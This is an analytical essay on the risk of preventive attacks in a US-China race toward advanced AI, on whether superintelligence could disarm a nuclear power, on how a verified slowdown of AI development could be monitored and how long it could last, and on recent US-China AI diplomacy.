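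If the loss is 100, the cost of attacking is 30 and an attack works half the time, the government attacks once it is more than 60 percent sure of the danger. If an attack always worked, as in Patell and Guest's model, the government would attack once it was more than 30 percent sure. If an attack worked less than 30 percent of the time, it would not attack even if it were certain of the danger.

Most of the expected harm to a state from attacking a nuclear power comes from the risk of nuclear war. The figure of 30 could consist of 10 for the fighting itself and 20 for a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war with a harm of 1,000. The table shows how much the answer depends on the target and the method. All the figures are invented, and the loss is 100 throughout.

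| Attack | Cost | Chance of working | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Bombing a country without nuclear weapons | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Bombing a nuclear power, 2% risk of nuclear war | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Bombing a nuclear power, 5% risk of nuclear war | 60 | 50% | Certainty is not enough |

If a leader thinks a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as a nuclear war, the loss in the last row becomes 1,000, and a belief of only 12 percent is enough. The first row illustrates Mueller's point that when a government has little to lose from an attack, it has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail. Hacking is therefore much more likely than bombing.

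The most detailed study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They consider what kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The last factor explains why an American superintelligence would worry China more than Britain. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their conclusion that the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If armies and economies take years to absorb AI, as Kapoor and his co-authors expect, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

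Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general. Although the state that is behind has more to fear, a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, and may be able to use it to make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. An American lead might therefore fail to keep the peace, because the United States might attack a rival to preserve it.

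### What secrecy does to the decision

Secrecy can lead a government to attack without any new evidence of what its rival can do. Suppose a government believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is attempting a breakout, and would attack at 60 percent. The rival's researchers then stop publishing. If a rival attempting a breakout would stop publishing 90 percent of the time, and an innocent one would do so 45 percent of the time to protect trade secrets, the government's estimate rises to 67 percent, which is enough for it to attack.

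Openness can also lead to an attack, by confirming the fears of a government that would otherwise have held back. For example, a government might attack if it were 70 percent sure that a rival's AI project was dangerous, but not if it were 40 percent sure. If it were 40 percent sure, inspectors who could tell it the truth would have a 40 percent chance of confirming the danger and causing an attack. They would have a 30 percent chance of preventing an attack if the government were already 70 percent sure. Openness should work better in practice than in this example, because a state that expects inspectors to find a breakout has less reason to attempt one.

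An inspection can also reveal which parts of a site to bomb. If knowing the layout of a rival's data centres raises the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 75 percent, the threshold for attacking drops from 60 to 40 percent. Inspectors would therefore do better to report how a rival is using its chips than to publish the weak points of its buildings.

A doubtful government would normally prefer to wait for better evidence, but a short response window can make it act on evidence that it knows is poor. If it is 65 percent sure that the danger is real, attacking now is worth 2.5 on average (0.65 × 0.5 × 100 − 30). Waiting to learn the truth, and attacking only if the danger is real, is worth 13 (0.65 × (0.5 × 100 − 30)). But if the rival is spreading its chips over many sites, so that a later attack would work only a third of the time, waiting is worth only about 2.2. The government then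 attacks now, despite a 35 percent chance that there is nothing to prevent.

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States concentrate on a resilient AI industry and on countering new weapons, whatever the pace of progress. A rival has less reason to attack a project that could survive. But a rival that sees these protections being added may prefer to attack before they are finished, so it is safer to build data centres this way from the start than to disperse them in a crisis.

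### Reasons to expect restraint

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that an attack would work. As Mazarr summarises their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Like Arnold and Abecassis, they doubt that a government would have good enough intelligence, or a clear enough red line, to justify a war. They also fear that if each country adopted a policy of attacking the other's AI projects, both would watch each other with an "intensity verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could start a war.

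A state might be able to slow a rival's leading AI company by sabotaging a few data centres, since these could hold most of the company's chips. But if the state fears that the rival country as a whole will pull ahead, it would have to stop the country's other companies too, because the researchers and customers of a destroyed project might just move to another one.

Wildeford and Delaney add that governments accept AI training as normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data centre is far outside what they accept in peacetime. A state would have to be very confident in a theory about superintelligence before it broke that norm. It would also have to fear retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even hacking could be very risky.

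China may also have better options than an attack. Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would keep it competitive without a war. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to copy their work and put it to better use. An attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

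Stealing a rival's model is a weaker substitute for attacking its project late in a race. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has far fewer than the United States. If the United States used millions of copies of a model to design the next one, China might steal the same model and still fall behind because it couldn't run as many copies.

### States that took the risk

States have sometimes risked nuclear war to avoid a lasting disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States took that risk rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not think the missiles changed the military balance much. A government might therefore run a similar risk over a rival's AI project if it thought the project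 would be decisive.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy rejected the air strike that several of his advisers wanted. He chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leaders time to back down, and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is better evidence that a nuclear power will make threats and risk war than that it will start by bombing its rival. Kennedy also had photographs of the missiles, while a state might not have such clear evidence of a rival's secret AI project.

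Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off its oil that summer, and Japan's leaders expected to become too weak to fight. They attacked the United States, despite its much larger economy, because peace also seemed to lead to defeat. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. He and his RAND colleagues have written that a state losing the race might be quite willing to accept the loss of its own AI projects in return for destroying a rival's better ones.

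The comparison with 1941 should worry people who want the strictest possible chip controls on China, but it has limits. Neither side had nuclear weapons then, and a shortage of chips doesn't immobilise a military the way an oil embargo immobilises a navy. China's industry and armed forces can keep working without the newest AI, at least until a rival has something they can't defend against.

### Earlier attacks on weapons programmes

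States have faced much the same decision over nuclear programmes. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A 1964 State Department study found that an attack would probably only delay China's programme, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

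The Americans had also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium. If they had bombed the plants they thought mattered most, they might have started a war and still failed to prevent the test. Under the rule, Johnson's advisers saw a moderate loss from a Chinese bomb, a poor chance of preventing it and serious harm from attacking.

Israel was in a very different position on June 7, 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The reactor was a single, visible target. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was busy fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate, and Israeli leaders believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence. But after the attack, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which made Iraq's nuclear work harder to see. Inspectors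 largely missed the programme until 1991.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack and bombed three sites, including one deep under a mountain. American estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years, and inspectors lost track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The attacks did not settle the dispute, and less than nine months later, on February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States began a much larger war on Iran.

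These attackers all chose targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about a strike on China's nuclear sites, but China already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not attack. No nuclear power has bombed another's homeland to stop it from becoming stronger. The cases are few, but they are strong evidence against an open attack by the United States or China on the other's AI projects, and much weaker evidence against sabotage.

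Delaying a nuclear programme by six months usually just means that the country gets the bomb six months later. In a close AI race, however, the saboteur could use those six months to overtake its rival. An attack that only delayed an AI project might therefore be more attractive than the record of Osirak and Iran suggests, as long as the victim did not retaliate in kind.

### Data centres as targets

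In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it was not trying to prevent a future AI breakthrough. The bombing had no visible effect on frontier American AI, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview a month later. The attack shows that a state at war will treat American data centres as targets, and Washington and Beijing both have to expect this in any war between them.

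American analysts are also discussing possible attacks on AI projects. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS in August 2026, recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise to rehearse how it could halt a Chinese AGI project and when it should try. Stokes writes that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China had AGI. This is one analyst's advice, and an exercise might persuade officials that the idea is unworkable. But Chinese officials can read the report too, and they have few ways of knowing whether the US government agrees with it.

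CNAS also gives a reason for restraint. It argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed. A government that accepted this would expect to lose less if a rival built AGI, so it would have less reason to attack.

### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

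The most a government could fear losing is its nuclear deterrent. To take that away, a rival would have to be able to either destroy the government's nuclear forces before they could be used or stop the missiles that survived. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could do either, because many things would have to go right and a defender could respond in many ways.

To destroy a rival's nuclear forces, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden warhead stores, and hit them all at nearly the same time. It would need to destroy every submarine because a single survivor could destroy many cities. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines has only a 60 percent chance of sinking them all, if the chances are independent. If it must also destroy 100 mobile launchers, with a 99 percent chance for each, its chance of complete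 success falls to 22 percent.

AI could improve these odds by combining data from many sensors, but the defender can respond with decoys and random movements. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if AI made the oceans transparent. Since nobody could rehearse the attack, the attacker's AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

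One successful cyberattack on a command system could disable many weapons at once, so an attacker might not have to destroy them one by one. Fearon answers that a government can disconnect these systems from outside networks far more thoroughly than it does now, and send orders with codes printed on paper. He also thinks the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or an invasion. RAND's Jim Mitre told senators in 2025 that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike", as The Washington Times (2025) reported, but he was describing an attack that stops the victim from retaliating with its own cyberattack, which is less ambitious than preventing retaliation by submarine.

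Missile defence looks even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled in by ship or truck. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale disputes the assumption that countermeasures would keep up. A country with much better AI could overcome each new countermeasure faster than the defender could think of another. pimpale estimates that such a country would need two to five years to be able to disarm its rival once its AI lead was large enough.

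Superior AI would help design new sensors and interceptors, but factories would still have to build them. The defender also has the easier task, because it needs only a few of its weapons to survive, while the attacker has to find nearly all of them. Even pimpale's estimate is longer than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the American lead will reach by 2028. A slow breakout would still be dangerous, because for two to five years the weaker country would have a working deterrent and could watch it becoming less reliable. A preventive attack would be most tempting during that period.

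If Fearon is right, coming second would harm a nuclear power much less than those in the AI race think. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the side willing to run more risk can beat a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its neighbours and the United States don't dare invade it. If China lost the race, it would still have its nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them to protect its most important interests.

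### How fear shortens a crisis

Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. A government confident its submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real, because it can retaliate afterwards, but if it thinks AI has revealed where they are, it may have to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land.

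In a hypothetical crisis, a government would lose 60 points in a war if it fired first and 100 if its rival did. Firing first makes sense only if the government is more than 60 percent sure that the rival is about to fire. If it believes that AI would let the rival destroy its whole arsenal, it might expect to lose 150 by being hit first, and the threshold falls to 40 percent. The rival can do the same calculation and becomes more nervous too, even if neither government has an AI that can find a submarine.

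In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. Automated systems might recognise some false alarms better than people do, but a frightened government may use their speed to respond sooner instead of checking the warning more carefully.

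Some of the countermeasures Fearon describes would make this worse. A government that feared that a hacker could seize control of its missiles in flight might program them before launch to need no further contact, but then it could not call them back. It might also hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory, where somebody could find them during a crisis. Fearon admits that such steps could be dangerous. They would preserve the threat of retaliation but reduce crisis stability. Quiet submarines and better protected communications are safer because they let a government wait.

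Fearon considers a deliberate nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about this kind of mutual fear in a crisis. He thinks AI might also discourage attacks, because if each side suspects that the other has hacked its systems, neither can be sure that a complicated attack will go to plan. This works only if commanders' doubts about their own systems outweigh their fear of the enemy.

### Taiwan

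A war over Taiwan could lead the United States or China to attack the other's AI projects when it would not have done so in peacetime. Much of the expected harm to the attacker comes from the war that an attack might start, so the additional harm is smaller if the two are already at war. If that harm falls from 30 to 10, the belief a government needs to justify an attack falls from 60 to 20 percent. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish to Beijing if the two countries were already fighting. Mueller adds that either side might also hit the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force concessions, even if it did not particularly fear superintelligence.

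According to Rendall and colleagues, the AI race also makes a war over Taiwan more likely, because China claims the island and so many of the world's advanced chips are made there. American developers buy most of those chips, so China could slow them down by blockading Taiwan, without attacking a data centre in the United States. This would be an extremely risky way to win an AI race, but Chinese leaders have other reasons for wanting Taiwan, and the chips could give them another reason to act in a crisis that began over something else.

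Better AI could also make a short war look possible. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable them early in an attack. The United States can reduce the temptation to attack by moving and hiding its forces, as it does with nuclear submarines. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders overall, since an attacker has to cross open ground or water where improved sensors can find it. But the defender needs time to adapt, and China might prefer to attack before then.

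### Wars among smaller powers

Wars that start elsewhere can also draw in great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) models this risk as the number of smaller wars multiplied by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. The paper assesses these factors qualitatively.

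Conflict researchers counted 61 wars and smaller armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. If great powers backed opposite sides in 5 percent of 60 such conflicts, 10 percent of those escalated dangerously, and diplomacy failed in 5 percent of the dangerous cases, the expected number of great-power wars would be 0.015. If AI made diplomacy fail in 10 percent of the dangerous cases instead, the expected number would double to 0.03.

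Kempkey and colleagues think AI could easily have this effect. In their view, Cold War proxy wars never grew into a war between the superpowers because leaders managed them carefully, and sometimes only barely succeeded. Those leaders had hours to decide, direct lines of communication and a shared idea of which actions might lead to nuclear war. Autonomous weapons could leave leaders less time to decide, and faked videos could make them distrust what they saw. AI might also help leaders manage crises, for instance by checking whether such videos are real.

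They see India and Pakistan as a particular danger, because both have nuclear weapons and, for the first time, great powers backing them on opposite sides. Smaller wars also let armies test new AI weapons, and a surprising success would give every other army a reason to hurry. A drone attack in a regional war could therefore convince the US or Chinese government that AI had changed the military balance, even if it showed nothing about either country's progress towards superintelligence.

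## How long a verified slowdown could last

Two governments that fear each other's AI projects could agree to slow them down. Neither would trust the other to comply, so the agreement would need verification, meaning checks that each country helps carry out on its own territory. The checks would have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and this probably gets harder the longer the slowdown lasts.

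### What inspectors could check

Under most proposals, each country would declare its large collections of AI chips and what it uses them for, and inspectors would look for false or missing declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to cheat. A country could lie about what its declared chips are doing, report forbidden work honestly and hope inspectors miss it, leave some work out of its reports, or hide chips. It will probably choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors would detect 99 percent of forbidden training in declared data centres but find only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a country that cheats would have about a 20 percent chance of being caught.

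Nobody can yet define dangerous AI precisely enough for an agreement to ban it, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking that nobody uses chips for large training runs. The checks would not cover machines too small for such runs. A limit on what models can do would be harder to enforce because measuring a frontier model's abilities remains difficult, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

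| Check | State in 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Possible now, but intrusive | Hidden sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now | A small, loyal group of cheats |
| Sensors on a chip's power supply | Tested on a single chip | Training disguised as permitted work, if the owner tampers with the reference recordings |
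| Recording network traffic and re-running samples | Designs and small pilots | Anything on chips without recorders |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Tampering by the chip's owner or maker |
| Spying and satellites | In use | Whatever a state hides well |

Interviews and whistleblowers work best when a violation involves many people. If each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 63 percent if 100 people know and about 10 percent if 10 do. As AI does more of the research, a cheater will need to trust fewer people.

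Sensors can monitor AI chips without depending on anyone's loyalty. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised. But if the chip's owner slipped 90 seconds of training into the half-hour recording used to set the program's threshold, the program could miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

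The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a more informative check. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between chips. The owner would keep the recordings and give the inspectors only digital fingerprints of them. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the data, but they would no longer match if the owner changed a record. Later the inspectors would pick random samples, and a sealed computer would re-run the declared work to see whether it produced the recorded traffic. If the inspectors checked one job in a thousand and a cheater needed to run 5,000 forbidden jobs, they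 would have a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one. They could also check training records by re-running a stretch of training between two saved versions of a model.

Most of this exists only on paper or in small pilots. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for the recording device. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of the re-running method on one rack of chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on 16 chips, in which an independent team will try to defeat the verification. Lucid Computing admits that it can't check undeclared chips and that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000 chips.

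IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on verification technology. It thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, and finds that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, explores how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust.

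Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips, because better algorithms or data could make up for a limit on chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some aren't ready to use. Research is probably harder to police than large training runs, since researchers can try out some ideas on very few chips.

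### Why states refuse inspections

Even perfect verification tools would not guarantee an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by using what it learned to attack or out-arm the other. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. The paper's model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

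Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

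Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two requirements to be worst when a weapon is small, resembles civilian technology, or sits next to other secrets. By these standards, chips are fairly good candidates for arms control, because they fill large buildings and a list of their owners reveals little. Baker and colleagues point out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped an attacker.

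The use of those chips is a much worse candidate for inspection, because the same chips can serve customers and train new models. The chips inspectors want to examine also hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code that embodies a company's methods. An inspector who stole these could give his country years of work on a hard drive, whereas a Soviet inspector who saw an American missile couldn't take it home.

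Digital secrets may also be easier to protect during an inspection than those at a missile base. A sealed computer could examine a model's weights and report only a pass or a fail, while it is much harder to limit what inspectors learn by walking around a base. Cankaya assumes that the inspecting country will try to steal everything it can, and proposes that both countries supply computers for the checks and compare the results. If this works, it greatly weakens the objection that openness is dangerous. But neither country is likely to risk its best models on a system that nobody has yet tested against a skilled state hacker.

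### Why a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long inspections can keep an agreement going, assuming they are possible. Gan models a leader and a follower that both pause their work on more capable AI. The follower could break out in secret, using its own research and what it learns from the leader (which Gan calls "diffusion").

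The follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up, so diffusion slows. Suppose the follower is six steps behind, and both countries advance one step a month. The follower gets 0.2 of its monthly step from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its current speed. By the time it is three steps behind, diffusion has fallen to 0.4 steps a month, and near the end almost all its progress comes from its own research.

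If a follower starts *G* behind, and each month its own research closes *a* of the gap and diffusion closes a share *δ* of what remains, it catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. In the example, *a* is 0.2, *G* is 6 and *δ* is about 0.13.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves. The model takes its six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and these imply that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured the real share, which matters a lot because a follower that relied only on its own research would catch a paused leader in about six months.

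### Why the window shrinks

Companies could keep building data centres for their customers during a pause in research. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts just as far behind, but it can do research faster and so catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

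This catch-up time is the response window in Gan's main example. It runs from the start of the cheating, so the leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the window closes. An inspection system that needed ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the slowdown but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes to find out how much monitoring each country would accept. Before monitoring costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the pause without a response from its rival gets 3.2, and the rival that keeps waiting gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.

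Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high. In the main example, the monitoring needed reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. Without counting monitoring, the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so both countries would rather race after month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months.

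| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the model's range) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

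Gan's pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies, but the agreement doesn't break down at that point.

Matched safety research makes a joint pause less likely to end in catastrophe, which raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't also make AI more capable. If it did, the follower could use it to catch up faster.

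The last row of the table is a bad sign for an agreement between the United States and China. In the main example, the follower's own research runs only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. China has about a seventh as many chips as the United States. If Chinese developers used theirs as well as American developers do, their research would run at about 38 percent of the American speed, and Gan's figures for similar cases suggest that cooperation would last between two and eight months. American export controls could lengthen that time.

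### Compared with a five-year pause

Plan A would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's cases. Agreeing to a longer pause doesn't help by itself, since cooperation still lasted only until month 19.1 when Gan tried a six-year pause with slower AI progress. If monitoring cost half as much, extrapolating from the catch-up times suggests a limit of a little over three years. The comparison is rough because Plan A would freeze AI at the level of top human experts, while Gan's example freezes it earlier, when AI has just automated the engineering work of building models.

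In the simple example, five years into a slowdown the follower's own research would have sped up 32-fold, from 0.2 to 6.4 steps a month, and it could close the six-step gap in less than a month. If computing power grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, catching up would take a little over two months. For a slowdown to last that long, inspectors would have to detect cheating within weeks, and the leader would have to restart almost immediately.

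Limiting how fast countries add chips would extend the time limit on a verified slowdown, and freezing the total would remove it as long as algorithms didn't improve. Baker and colleagues mention limits on making and acquiring chips as a costly way to keep verification workable. These limits would be costly because customers need those chips too. Governments could also begin with a shorter pause, tighten inspections as the window shrinks, and renew the agreement only if they still trusted the checks. Gan expects that the prospect of repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, but the model doesn't include them.

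### What the dates depend on

Gan doesn't present these dates as forecasts. The values given to survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence, and the figures for AI progress come from an illustrative scenario. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, though Kimpson's experiment gives some reason to doubt this.

The monitoring costs look too high if they represent only money. In the main example, a country initially spends more on monitoring than it would on developing frontier AI. Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of recorders at the edge of a data centre at less than 0.01 percent of the site's cost, although recorders between the chips are harder to install. If monitoring is this cheap, cooperation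 could last much longer than 19 months, until the window became too short for anyone to respond.

Governments might want more protection than the agreement in the model would give them. A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. A leader who expected to lose everything if a rival's breakout succeeded would probably not sign.

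A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily help sustain cooperation either. Gan assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, but in the underlying scenario the risk is 80 percent. At that level, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation therefore works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

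How long a slowdown can last also depends on what the follower gains by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it for a cyberattack. If only finishing first matters, a secret advance by the follower is much less of a threat.

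Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might reveal. Coe and Vaynman account for the secrets but leave out the inspection budget, which they consider negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They may well be right about that for AI. By Gan's formula, leaked methods that sped up either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 percent would shorten the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. Stolen weights would be far worse, because they could close the gap at once. Any secret progress would then put the follower ahead, and if being ahead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter secret work. A leader therefore has good reason to refuse inspections until sealed computers and digital fingerprints work outside a laboratory.

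## Whether common standards, warning channels or a joint project would help

Governments that can't verify a slowdown could still warn each other about AI accidents or agree on how to test models. They could also go much further and build advanced AI together. So far the United States and China have agreed only to warnings and talks.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Talks between the United States and China have a poor record. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran American diplomat recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to try again. China's foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the two governments, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised discussions on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups.

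Expectations were low when Xi came to Washington in September. Trump said on September 24 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that Bessent's team had already proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

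The White House announced late on September 25 that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day, but wrote "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel is therefore for AI in general, not only superintelligence. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

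Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a fragile rapprochement with a good deal of hand-holding. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

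Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed always to keep humans "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These two rules differ, because a program that picks out one truck as a target is making a military decision but hardly taking a major military action. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a much narrower statement, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

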